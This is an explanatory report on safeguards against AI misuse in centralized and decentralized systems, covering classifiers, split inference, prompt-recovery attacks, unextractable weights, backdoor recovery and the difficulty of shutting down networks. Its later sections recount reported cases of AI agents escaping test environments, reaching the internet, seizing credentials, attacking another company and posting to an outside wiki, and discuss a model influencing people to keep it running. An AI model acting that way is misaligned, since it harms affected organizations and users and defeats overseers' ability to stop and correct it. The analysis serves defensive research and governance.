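Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can decide who may use that copy and for what, whether they are a clinic running the model on its own machines or someone who wants help breaking into other people's computers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check every request first. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, an AI company that serves its models this way, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

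### The controls a request meets

A request to a centralized service can meet six controls:

1. Identity check. The service asks a new user for a phone number, a payment card or, for riskier uses, proof of identity.
2. Input classifier. A separate program, often a smaller model, reads the request and blocks it if it seems to ask for something forbidden.
3. Trained refusal. The developer has trained the model to decline harmful requests.
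4. Output classifier. Another program reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.
5. Monitoring across sessions. Staff and software compare many requests from the same account or from similar ones. This can expose someone who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.
6. Account ban. The service closes the accounts of people it catches.

Before serving a model, the company decides whether to release it at all. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it believes more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The pause was voluntary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic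 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so a competitor with equally weak classifiers could have released its own models.

Classifiers that were good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. Amodei gave no error rates in that passage, but suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. The other five harmful requests get through, and a more capable model gives more help with each of them. The company can make the classifier stricter, but it will then block more harmless requests.

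Bans make an imperfect classifier more useful. If the service closes an account the first time it catches a harmful request, and catches 80% of them, a persistent attacker gets an average of one harmful request answered for every four accounts. If it catches only 20%, the average is four per account. The attacker can continue by opening new accounts, so bans depend on the identity check. Resellers weaken both bans and identity checks, because the developer may see only the reseller's account. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial services reselling models such as GPT-5.

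Training a model to refuse harmful requests also doesn't prevent every unsafe answer. When Tao and colleagues sent harmful requests to a model that only honest participants had fine-tuned, a judge model rated about a quarter of the answers unsafe. They tested a small open model, and the leading companies' models may well refuse more reliably.

### What remains with open weights

Identity checks, classifiers, monitoring and bans all need a point through which every request passes. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model at home, their requests don't pass through such a point. The developer can publish a classifier with the model, but can't make anyone use it.

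The only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the model's trained refusals, which the user can remove with further training. Long (2024) warns in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that versions without safeguards can then spread widely. The developer also cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Many users of open models still run them on somebody else's computers, however. Kryś and colleagues point out that running these models at scale takes specialized chips, which are mostly in data centers and cost more than most people can afford. The owner of the data center can therefore intervene. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, had open weights. Each request sent to those models through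 OpenRouter passed through at least one company that could have checked it.

Decentralized inference could remove this remaining checkpoint. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might leave no obvious party to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene.

### Three designs for decentralized inference

Networks of independent machines mostly serve open models because serving a proprietary model would reveal its weights to participants, according to *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025). These networks differ in what each operator can see.

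The simplest design puts a whole model on each machine. The machine's operator receives the user's text and can read, filter, log or refuse it, just as a company could. But the operator's decision applies only to that machine, so a user who is refused can try another. Monitoring across sessions is also harder, because someone who spreads 100 requests evenly over 50 machines shows each operator only two of them. The operators could pool their logs, but then all of them could see every user's prompts.

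Petals introduced a design for models too large for a home computer, in which each machine holds some of the layers. It works as follows:

1. The user's program turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, using a lookup table on the user's own computer.
2. It picks a chain of machines that together hold all the layers.
3. The vectors pass through these machines in order, and each machine applies its layers.
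4. The user's program takes the final results, calculates which token is likely to come next and chooses one. It then repeats the process with the new token.

Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues built the system in 2022 for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience project had released. After compression, the model would fit on 22 machines with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory each.

Operators in this design receive numbers rather than readable text, so they cannot use an ordinary text filter. An operator can log the numbers or refuse to process them, but the software handles a refusal as it would a crash. It drops the machine, finds a replacement and sends it the earlier inputs so that the session can continue. Only the user can filter the answer before it appears, because the user's program chooses the words.

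Operators can also run the model inside trusted execution environments. The user's program first checks which software the protected chip is running, then encrypts the request so that only this software can read it. The operator cannot see the request or the answer, so it can refuse only by turning away a user or switching off the machine. The software can still filter, log or refuse requests, so whoever writes it sets the rules. If the code is public, users can read those rules in advance.

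Borzunov and colleagues mention such hardware as a possible future improvement to Petals. The main problem in controlling misuse is that another operator can offer the same open model without filters, and people with harmful requests will go there. A developer could prevent this by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to machines that run approved software. The developer would then control access to the model even though other people owned the machines. Google's key service already releases keys this way for the data that phones contribute to training.

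### Recovering prompts from intermediate results

Splitting the layers among servers does not reliably hide the user's text. In Petals, the table that maps tokens to vectors is public, so whoever runs the first layers can match each incoming vector to its token. They can read the answer as well as the question, because each new token goes back through the chain to produce the next one.

Machines further along the chain receive numbers that earlier layers have transformed, but these can reveal the prompt too. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) studies an attacker who runs one machine in a network like Petals and also uses the network as a customer. The attacker submits sentences, records the numbers that arrive at the attacker's machine and trains a classifier to recognize which words produced them.

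This works because the numbers at each position depend mostly on the word at that position. Luo and colleagues compared two sentences that differed only in the fourth word, "dog" or "cat". After the first layer, the numbers differed far more at the fourth position than at any later one.

Attackers who could submit unlimited sentences recovered more than 90% of the prompts' content, even when their practice text came from a different source than the victims' prompts. Attackers with few submissions and no practice text typically achieved more than 50% accuracy. Early layers leaked more than later ones.

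*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, which is realistic when the weights are open. The attacker's program starts with random vectors, runs them through the early layers and compares the output with the numbers it received. It adjusts the vectors 2,000 times to reduce the difference, then replaces each vector with the nearest token.

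The researchers tested this on patients' questions to doctors, which averaged 112 tokens. With Qwen3-30B, the attacker recovered 99.47% of the tokens (recall), and 99.90% of the tokens it produced were correct (precision). The lowest recall for any model on these questions was 92.10%. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports nearly perfect recovery.

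Adding random noise to the intermediate results, or setting some of them to zero, did not stop the attack by Fan and colleagues. They defended against it more successfully with noise calculated to maximize the reconstruction error while changing the model's answer as little as possible. These attackers all follow the network's rules and only analyze what they receive, so users would see no sign of an attack. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only machines they trust or to set up their own network.

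### Privacy against monitoring

An operator who wants to screen requests for misuse needs the same information as one who wants to spy on users. Reconstructing every prompt by Fan and colleagues' method would take thousands of passes through the early layers. The operator could instead train a probe to recognize harmful requests from the intermediate results, much as defenders use probes to detect active backdoors. This would take far less computing, but noise that protects the user's prompt might also keep the probe from detecting harmful requests.

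A network like Petals can therefore expose a patient's medical question while leaving ordinary filters unable to read a request for help with an attack.

Protected hardware offers a compromise, because software can screen a request without showing it to a person. But a centralized company can have its staff review flagged requests to check whether the classifier was right, and a network that wants to do this has to let some prompts leave the protected hardware. To monitor users across sessions, it also has to keep records that link each person's requests and share those records among machines. It could publish a rule for both, for example that only flagged requests go to a reviewer and that the software deletes the rest after 30 days. Users would have to decide whether to accept the rule, as they do with a company's privacy policy, but the hardware would let them check that the software follows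 it.

### Models whose weights nobody can extract

If a network could keep its participants from copying the model, people could use the model only through the network. Pluralis Research has proposed a way to do this, mainly for commercial reasons. Contributors have to recover the cost of training, but anyone who could copy the finished model could run it more cheaply in a data center and leave the contributors with no revenue.

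A contributor who is given only one stage of the model could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) therefore proposes changing the weights repeatedly so that stages copied at different times don't fit together.

Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies by 4, so an input of 1 gives 12. The network then doubles the first multiplier and halves the second, making them 6 and 2, and the result is still 12. Later it multiplies the first by 5 and divides the second by 5, making them 30 and 0.4, and the result is again 12. Someone who copied the first stage before this last change and the second stage after it has multipliers of 6 and 0.4, which give 2.4 instead of 12.

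The real system does this with matrices. If *V* holds the last weights of one stage and *U* the first weights of the next, the network picks a random invertible matrix *T* and replaces *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*<sup>−1</sup>*U*. The product stays the same, because *VTT*<sup>−1</sup>*U* = *VU*. Both machines then discard *T*. A newcomer has to wait until this has happened twice before joining, since someone who obtained stages from consecutive moments could work out how to fit them together.

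With a change every 30 seconds, a one-billion-parameter Llama model took about 3% longer to respond and needed 10% more graphics memory. Combining stages from different times produced a model that predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Further training could repair it, but this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

This evidence is promising but early. Long and colleagues used small models, simulated the network on a single machine, and assumed that most participants are honest. They did not study leaks through timing or memory. An attacker who could feed the same input to the network at two different times could calculate the missing matrix, though they consider this impractical and easy to prevent.

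The protection also depends on the number of stages. Suppose a model has seven stages, all open to contributors, and the network assigns machines to them at random. Someone with seven machines would cover all seven stages about 0.6% of the time. At one attempt a minute, this would take less than three hours on average. With 20 stages and 20 machines, the chance would be about one in 43 million per attempt. A small network would therefore need strict admission checks as well.

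If the method works at scale, the network could require a credential for every request, screen requests where they enter and withdraw credentials from people who misuse the model. But somebody has to issue the credentials and write the rules. Long proposes giving contributors credentials in proportion to the computing they supply and letting them pass these on. Someone the network would have rejected might then buy a credential.

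Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of such a model, and that this could help people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants with diverse interests jointly monitor the model and enforce usage policies, and that the network publish measurements for outsiders to check. Their proposal leaves open who would choose those participants and how the policies would bind an operator who disagrees.

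In Pluralis-8B, the Authorizer could have enforced such policies because every machine needed its approval to join, but Pluralis alone ran it. A network could instead require several independent organizations to sign each credential, so that entry would still be controlled but no single organization could admit a machine by itself.

The table shows who can apply each control. The columns for whole models and split layers assume open weights.

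| Control | Centralized service | User's own machine, open weights | Whole model on each node | Layers split among nodes | Protected hardware | Unextractable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Company | Nobody | Each operator, for its own machine | Each operator, for its own machine | Approved software | Whoever issues credentials |
| Trained refusals | In the model | In the model until the user removes them | In the model unless the operator removes them | In the model, but users can train around them | In the approved copy | In the model until the participants retrain it |
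| Input and output classifiers | Company | Only the user | Each operator | Operators can screen inputs only by analyzing intermediate results, and can't screen outputs | Approved software | Whoever runs the entry and exit points |
| Monitoring across sessions | Company | Nobody | Only operators who share logs | Only operators who share logs and can interpret them | Approved software, if it keeps linked records | Whoever runs the entry point |
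| Account bans | Company | Nobody | Each operator, for its own machine | Each operator, but the user's program finds another machine | Approved software, if machines share a list | Whoever issues credentials |
| Withholding release | Company | No longer possible | No longer possible | No longer possible | Whoever holds the key, if the weights are encrypted | Participants, if enough of them refuse to serve it |

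### Would shared control make misuse less likely?

Long argues that decentralized development would reduce the overall risk from the most advanced models. Today a few companies keep their training data and methods secret, and people in other countries have little say in how the models behave. In the network Long proposes, the data and training methods would be public and contributors would share in decisions. No one could extract the weights, so no single person could retrain the model for harmful purposes. Long also expects companies to feel less pressure to race one another once pooled computing produces better models than any of them could train alone.

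Some of this is persuasive. A centralized service protects the public only as well as its owner chooses to, and customers can't easily check how well it does so. Anthropic's pause, for example, was its own decision. Central control also hasn't kept models contained. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and that some broke into real systems.

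Public data and training methods would not remove the entire risk of poisoned models, although Long writes that they would. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and publishing the data would not by itself have shown anyone which documents to inspect. Unextractable weights would also prevent outsiders from running tests that need the complete model.

If an unextractable network let users train their own added parameters, as Petals does, one user might be able to train around the model's refusals without anyone's approval. In Petals, the user trains a small set of these parameters while other machines do part of the calculation and leave their own weights unchanged. Long is right that changing the shared weights would require many participants to cooperate, but a user may not need to change them.

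Shared decisions about individual requests are even harder to enforce, because when one machine refuses a request, another machine in the same stage can still process it. The network blocks a request only if every machine in at least one stage refuses it.

Suppose a model's layers are split into seven stages and each operator runs one machine. Nine operators in ten refuse a certain request and the tenth accepts it. With 10 machines in each stage, the chance that the user can find a willing machine for every stage is (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>)<sup>7</sup>, or about 5%. With 50 machines in each stage, it is 96%. As the network grows, a small minority of operators becomes enough to serve a request that all the others refuse. Splitting the layers does make refusal somewhat more effective, since the chance would be 99.9% if each of the 70 machines in the smaller network held the whole model.

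A network can avoid this problem by making all machines follow one decision, such as accepting only requests with a valid credential. Operators could still alter their software and cooperate to ignore that rule, unless protected hardware or an admission service kept them out. Shared governance can therefore control misuse only if the network can enforce its decisions on operators who voted against them.

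### The marginal-risk test

How much these controls matter depends on what people could do without the service. Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to judge decentralized AI by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. They think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized AI stays well behind the leading models and society can develop sufficient defenses.

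The most important existing tools are open models that anyone can download. Mozilla reported that in September 2026 the best of these scored three points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

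A decentralized network that serves an open model mainly helps people who lack the hardware to run it themselves, since people with enough hardware already have the same capability. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. A network that served the best open model would give someone with a single GPU an extra 20 points. That person could already rent the same model from a commercial host, so the network's real effect is to let them use it without a company that might check their requests.

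Slow speeds may limit the harm for now. Long and colleagues cite a rate of 6 tokens per second for Petals with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an AI agent would need about 46 hours to complete a task that required writing a million tokens. Faster networks would reduce this limitation.

Decentralized training currently adds even less to the risk of misuse. Covenant-72B, which was trained this way, scored about as well on a general knowledge test as a model Meta released in 2023. Someone looking for help with an attack would do better to download one of the leading open models.

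The test suggests that controlling access to a closed model gives others time to prepare for its dangerous capabilities, for example by fixing the software flaws it can find. If open models catch up in four months, a company that withholds such a capability gives others roughly that long. The published gap compares models that people can already use, so open models are further behind any stronger model that a company has withheld.

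An average can also hide large differences between abilities. When models had to find several pieces of information in a million-token text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, but open models matched or beat closed ones at building websites. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore compare its specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, with what open models can do. Even then, if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release might pass this comparison while the total risk keeps growing.

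The result would be very different if an unextractable model were better than anything people could download, because people with harmful requests couldn't get the same capability from a downloaded model. Long thinks paying contributors could produce such models, because payment has already attracted enormous resources to Bitcoin. By Long's estimate, Bitcoin mining averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the power of the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. This remains a distant prospect, because mining machines can't train language models and Covenant-72B used only about 160 chips. But if such a network did overtake the companies, its rules would matter as much as a leading company's do now.

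## Responding when something goes wrong

Some attacks and some misuse will get past even good controls. Someone then has to limit the damage, and the work usually falls into six steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar sequence for a centralized developer:

1. Notice that something may be wrong. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among its channels.
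2. Decide whether it is a real incident, how serious it is and what to do.
3. Contain the harm, for example by halting a run or closing an account.
4. Find the cause and work out what else it affected.
5. Repair the model or the safeguard that failed.
6. Inform the people affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities.

The table shows who has the authority and the means for each step. Multi-site training works like centralized development here.

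| Step | Centralized | Federated | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Decentralized inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer | Coordinator, if it can read updates, and each party | Validator and any participant | Pluralis, largely from what machines report | Each operator, for requests it can read |
| Decide | Developer | Coordinator or the parties, depending on their agreement | Covenant AI | Pluralis | Each operator |
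| Contain | Developer | Coordinator can end the rounds, parties can stop using their copies | Validator can reject updates, Covenant AI can end the run | Pluralis, through credentials or the end stages | Each operator, for its own machine |
| Find the cause | Developer | Coordinator, with each party searching its own records | Anyone with the stored updates, up to a point | Pluralis, from checkpoints and reports | Operators who pool their logs |
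| Repair | Developer | Coordinator and parties together | Covenant AI, if contributors load the corrected model | Pluralis, if workers reload their stages | Whoever publishes the weights, if operators install them |
| Inform | Developer, which knows its customers | Coordinator, which knows the parties | Covenant AI, by public notice | Pluralis, which knows the accounts | Nobody has a full list of users |

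Containing an incident can mean stopping training, stopping a service or recalling copied weights. A project that can do one of these may be unable to do the others. Stopping training keeps the model from changing, but people can still use the existing version. Stopping a service cuts off its customers, but not anyone who has a copy of the weights. A recall would require every holder to delete their copy, and nobody could check that they had. A company that keeps its weights private doesn't need a recall unless someone steals them.

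### How OpenAI paused its training

On September 20, 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet, although it should have had only an offline copy of the web. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown system then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

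OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. It wrote that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on October 1.

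OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the repaired environment as offline, with several layers of isolation. OpenAI also used its strongest models to search for ways out, and they found new paths to the internet. Three weeks after the restart, the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL.

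OpenAI had the information, the authority and the means to stop the run, but stopping still took hours because one mechanism didn't work. This was its second pause in under three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks in late July after its agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. It announced better security in August, but the improvements did not close the gap that the model used in September. Any project, shared or centralized, should test its stop mechanism before it needs it and look for related weaknesses before restarting.

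The restart was OpenAI's own decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days earlier, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### When one organization fails

A single organization can respond quickly, but its mistakes can affect everyone who depends on it and some people who don't. Kahn reports that OpenAI acknowledged dozens of further incidents in which agents being tested took unauthorized actions online. Some incidents affected government websites in the US and Australia, and in others the agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about such activity.

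Theft of a model's weights would be harder to repair, because the company could close its own service but could not withdraw the stolen copy. During the July incident, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An intruder with enough access of this kind might copy a model's weights.

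Outsiders may also learn about an incident late. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Eleven days after that admission, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing such behavior, along with six reports.

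An organizer would have had more trouble keeping quiet about an attack on Covenant-72B, because every participant could read the updates. But in a federated project where only the coordinator reads the updates, the hospitals depend on it to tell them about an attack.

### Removing a hostile contributor during training

If an auditor repeats part of a contributor's work and gets a different result, the organizer first has to rule out an honest error, such as a rounding difference or a faulty chip. It can leave out the contributor's updates while another machine repeats the work. This does little harm compared with expelling honest contributors, and in one test most of the workers that SENTINEL flagged were honest.

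Excluding a participant is quick once it has been identified. Pluralis could have stopped renewing the machine's credential, and Covenant-72B's validator could have stopped choosing the contributor's updates. Hospitals that use secure aggregation may have to suspend the whole project, because they may know only the round in which the trouble began, not which hospital caused it. The equivalent in centralized development is blocking a source of poisoned text or an employee's account.

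The attacker's earlier updates are still in the model at this point. If the organizer knows what the backdoor does but not who planted it, Covenant-72B's records would let an investigator look for the update that caused it. The investigator starts from the last clean checkpoint and recomputes the next round about 17 times, leaving out a different accepted update each time. If the backdoor disappears only when one particular update is left out, that update probably caused it. This requires no new training, because the investigator only adds up stored numbers and tests the resulting models. The experiment works less well if the attacker spread the backdoor over many rounds or identities, because no single update then makes much difference.

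The organizer should then recheck everything else the responsible contributor sent and look for other accounts that joined at the same time or sent similar updates.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to a checkpoint from before the attack removes the harm completely, along with all the honest work done since. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B trained at about 170,000 tokens a second. Undoing one day at that speed loses

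170,000 × 86,400 ≈ 14.7 billion tokens

or about 3% of the 500-billion-token run. If investigators knew only that the attack had begun sometime in the past ten days, they would have to discard 147 billion tokens, or 29% of the run. Pluralis saved the weights every 500 steps, so up to 500 more steps could be lost in either case.

Centralized developers routinely restore checkpoints after hardware faults. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta owns all the machines and can restart them together. In a run like Covenant-72B, where contributors compute the new model themselves, each has to load the old checkpoint. Anyone who missed the notice would keep training the poisoned version and send updates that didn't fit the restored one.

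The organizer should also decide in advance whether honest contributors keep their payment for work that a rollback discards, because contributors who would lose it have a reason to oppose the rollback.

Poisoned text can require a much longer rollback than a hostile update. If the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment were spread evenly over its 260 billion tokens, the first would appear after about a billion, so only checkpoints from the first 0.4% of the run would be clean. The developer might not have to go back that far, because 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor. It could try removing the remaining poisoned documents, resuming from a checkpoint about 40% of the way through, and testing whether the backdoor returns.

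### Why subtracting the bad updates doesn't work

Subtracting the attacker's updates from the finished model does not remove all of the attack's effects. Every honest contributor who trained after the attack started from the poisoned weights, so the attack also changed their updates.

Suppose a weight's best value is 1.0, and each round of honest training moves it half of the remaining distance. The weight is at 0.5 when an attacker adds 4, raising it to 4.5. Three rounds of honest training then bring it to 2.75, 1.88 and 1.44. Without the attack, it would have reached 0.94. If the organizer now subtracts the attacker's 4, the weight falls to −2.56, much further from 1.0 than before the repair, because honest training had already undone most of the damage.

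Knowing when the harm began is more useful to the organizer than having the attacker's updates. If the organizer knows the date, it can restart from a clean checkpoint without identifying the attacker, though it then needs better screening to prevent a repeat. If it has only the attacker's updates, it can delete them but still has to work out what the other participants would have sent without them.

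*FedRecover*, which Cao, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates exactly that:

1. During training, the coordinator stores the model from every round and each participant's update.
2. After identifying the attackers, it returns to the starting model and replays the rounds without them.
3. In most rounds, it doesn't ask the honest participants to train again. It estimates what each would have sent as *û* = *u* + *H*(*ŵ* − *w*). Here *u* is the stored update, *w* is the original model in that round, *ŵ* is the recovered model, and *H* describes how the update changes when the weights change.
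4. From time to time, it asks the participants for real updates so that the estimation errors don't build up.

In the example, the first honest update after the attack was −1.75. Each increase of 1 in the weight lowers the honest update by 0.5, so *H* is −0.5. Without the attack, the weight would have been 0.5 instead of 4.5. The estimated update is −1.75 − 0.5 × (0.5 − 4.5) = 0.25, which moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, exactly as honest training would have done.

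In a real model, *H* changes during training and the coordinator can only approximate it. Cao and colleagues tested small classifiers, so the method may work less well for large language models. The coordinator must also read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents, and identify all the attackers. If the coordinator misses one, it will rebuild that attacker's contribution too.

The storage needed depends on the size of the updates. Ten hospitals that exchange an 80-megabyte adapter for 100 rounds produce about 80 gigabytes. Covenant-72B's compressed updates were about 2 gigabytes each, and the run accepted roughly 93,000 of them, for a total of more than 180 terabytes.

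A later method, described in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), reduces both storage and computing by keeping only selected parts of the history and starting the replay from a later model that the attackers had not yet affected much. Finding that model still depends on knowing when the attack began to have a substantial effect.

### Unlearning

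Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. The only way to be sure is to retrain from scratch without the harmful material. Faster methods train the existing model a little further, for example by pairing inputs that contain a backdoor trigger with normal answers.

This can work well when the developer knows the trigger, because the developer can then measure whether the backdoor still responds to it. The developer should also test variations of the trigger, since part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. When the trigger is unknown, the developer can only continue training on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. That worked well against Zhu and colleagues' backdoor but not against the one Ersoy and colleagues planted from a pipeline stage.

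Unlearning is therefore a reasonable emergency repair while a project prepares a rollback. For a model already in use, it may be the developer's only feasible repair.

### A backdoor found after release

If a researcher discovered a backdoor in the published weights of a model such as Covenant-72B, the developer would have to deal with downloaded copies it couldn't reach.

Covenant AI can confirm the finding by running its own test of the trigger. It can remove the files from its own pages within minutes. To find the cause, it can search its checkpoints for the first one that has the backdoor, then examine the updates accepted around that time. It can repair the model by retraining from a clean checkpoint or by unlearning, then sign and publish a corrected version, but none of these steps changes the copies on other people's machines.

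Warning users is the main way to contain the harm. The warning should list the hashes of the affected files so that people can check their own copies. A quantized or fine-tuned copy has a different hash but may still have the backdoor, so the warning should also name the known models derived from the original. The developers of those models will have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected model or show that the backdoor is gone.

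Publishing the trigger would let people test such descendants, but also let attackers use the backdoor against anyone who has not updated. The developer can reduce this risk by privately telling the largest hosts and giving them a few days to replace the model before publishing the details. Many people use open models through commercial hosts, so a handful of hosts could protect a large share of users. But hosts can ignore the request, and people who run the model at home may never see the warning.

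A centralized company could replace the model on its own servers for all its customers at once. But customers can't inspect a closed model's weights, so the company or one of its employees would probably have to find the backdoor first. In a federated project, the coordinator at least knows which hospitals received the model and can ask each one to confirm that it has stopped using the model.

### A misuse campaign against a running service

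In a misuse campaign, the model works as intended but people use it to do harm, so rolling back the weights wouldn't help. For example, a group might use 200 accounts to get help breaking into company networks, splitting the task into requests that each look harmless.

A centralized company may notice the pattern across accounts. It can ban them and search its logs for others that sent similar requests. If new accounts keep appearing, it can make its classifiers stricter, though this would also block more harmless requests. If the company receives a million requests a day, raising the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.5% to 2% would block about 15,000 more of them each day. The company can also suspend the model entirely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small-scale suspension, in which the company paused internal access to a model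 after seeing failures that its tests had not covered, then added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

The company can also check its logs to see which requests it answered, then warn likely victims and tell other providers what to look for. Stopping the service doesn't undo the help the attackers have already received.

On a decentralized network, the campaign is harder to spot, and a group that one operator blocks can switch to another. Even if the operators notice it, there may be no one with enough of the logs to identify the victims or with the responsibility to warn them. To respond, operators need to agree beforehand on who receives reports, which records to keep, and who can issue a shared block.

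### The no-off problem

Long calls the difficulty of halting a model that many parties run together the "no-off problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of such networks. A company's staff can cut the power to its servers, but a network keeps running as long as the machines still online can hold the whole model. Paying contributors makes the network harder to stop, because existing contributors would have to give up income and newcomers would have to turn it down. Long also considers whether a model could influence people to supply it with more machines.

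Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time to stop the network. If the model is divided into stages, only the machines in one stage would all have to leave, but in a large network that is as unlikely as every machine in a stage refusing the same request. Any machines that remain can pass copies to newcomers. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B kept its speed through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. This tolerance for departures would also help a network survive a partial shutdown.

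Outsiders could try to stop a training run by joining it and deliberately sending bad updates. Long describes this as a possible emergency measure if the network checks only some of the work and punishes cheating by taking deposits, since an attacker such as a government might be willing to lose its deposit. If the network could check all the work almost perfectly and with little overhead, the measure would fail, and physically disrupting communications might be the only option. So better checks against attackers can make a run harder to stop. Bad updates also wouldn't affect a finished model that people were already running.

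The largest existing projects don't have this problem to the degree that Long fears, because a few organizations could still stop them:

- Pluralis could have ended Pluralis-8B by switching off the first or last stage, or by letting the machines' credentials expire.
- Covenant-72B depended on training text that Covenant AI hosted, on a validator that chose the updates, and on Cloudflare's storage. Losing any of these would have halted the run at least until someone set up a replacement.
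- Bittensor could probably have driven away many of Covenant-72B's contributors by suspending their payments.

These central points may disappear. According to Kryś and colleagues, full decentralization is a stated goal of the field, and developers who recognize the no-off problem have no clear solution to it.

To keep a network stoppable, its designers could give a stop key to each of five independent organizations and have every machine halt when any three of them sign an order. This would prevent one organization from stopping the run by mistake or under pressure. Operators could remove the code that checks for stop orders, so the admission service would also have to reject machines without it.

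Shutting down a run or a network also doesn't remove the copies of the model that people already have. Every Covenant-72B contributor held the full weights, so any of them could have kept using the latest version after the run ended. On Petals, people who lost access to a model with open weights could download it and run it elsewhere. Pluralis could do the most to keep its model from spreading, because no contributor was meant to hold all the stages.

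### Who controlled Covenant's network after the run

Covenant AI finished Covenant-72B in March 2026 and left Bittensor on April 10 after a dispute with Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. The company had run three of the network's subnets, which are separate markets for particular kinds of AI work.

After Covenant left, contributors restarted all three subnets from its open-source code without a central operator, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*. The subnet that had trained Covenant-72B was renamed Teutonic, and a training run for a trillion-parameter model was planned there for the second half of May. BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain projects, and its account dates from April 22, less than two weeks after Covenant's departure. The account is weak evidence that the restarted subnets could complete another large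 run without the team that had prepared the data and adjusted the training schedule.

If the account is right, Covenant AI could stop its own work but couldn't shut down the subnets by leaving, because the code and weights were public and others could take over. That protects contributors if an organizer gives up or goes bankrupt, but it also means an organizer who discovers a serious danger can't count on being able to end the project.

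The restarted subnets still depended on Bittensor for payments and rules. On April 20, Steeves proposed making subnet owners lock up tokens for months or years, with their voting rights and ownership depending on how much they kept locked. This would discourage sudden departures but give more power to people with many tokens. Under such rules, someone with enough tokens might gain control of a subnet and decide what it trains and whether it continues, without owning any of the computers that do the work.

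## What governments can see and whom they can hold responsible

A government that wants to intervene in a dangerous training run has to know about the run and find someone it can give an order to. Both are fairly easy with the leading AI companies, because their data centers are too large to hide and few firms can afford them. Lawmakers can single out the largest runs by how much computation they use.

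### How governments find the largest runs

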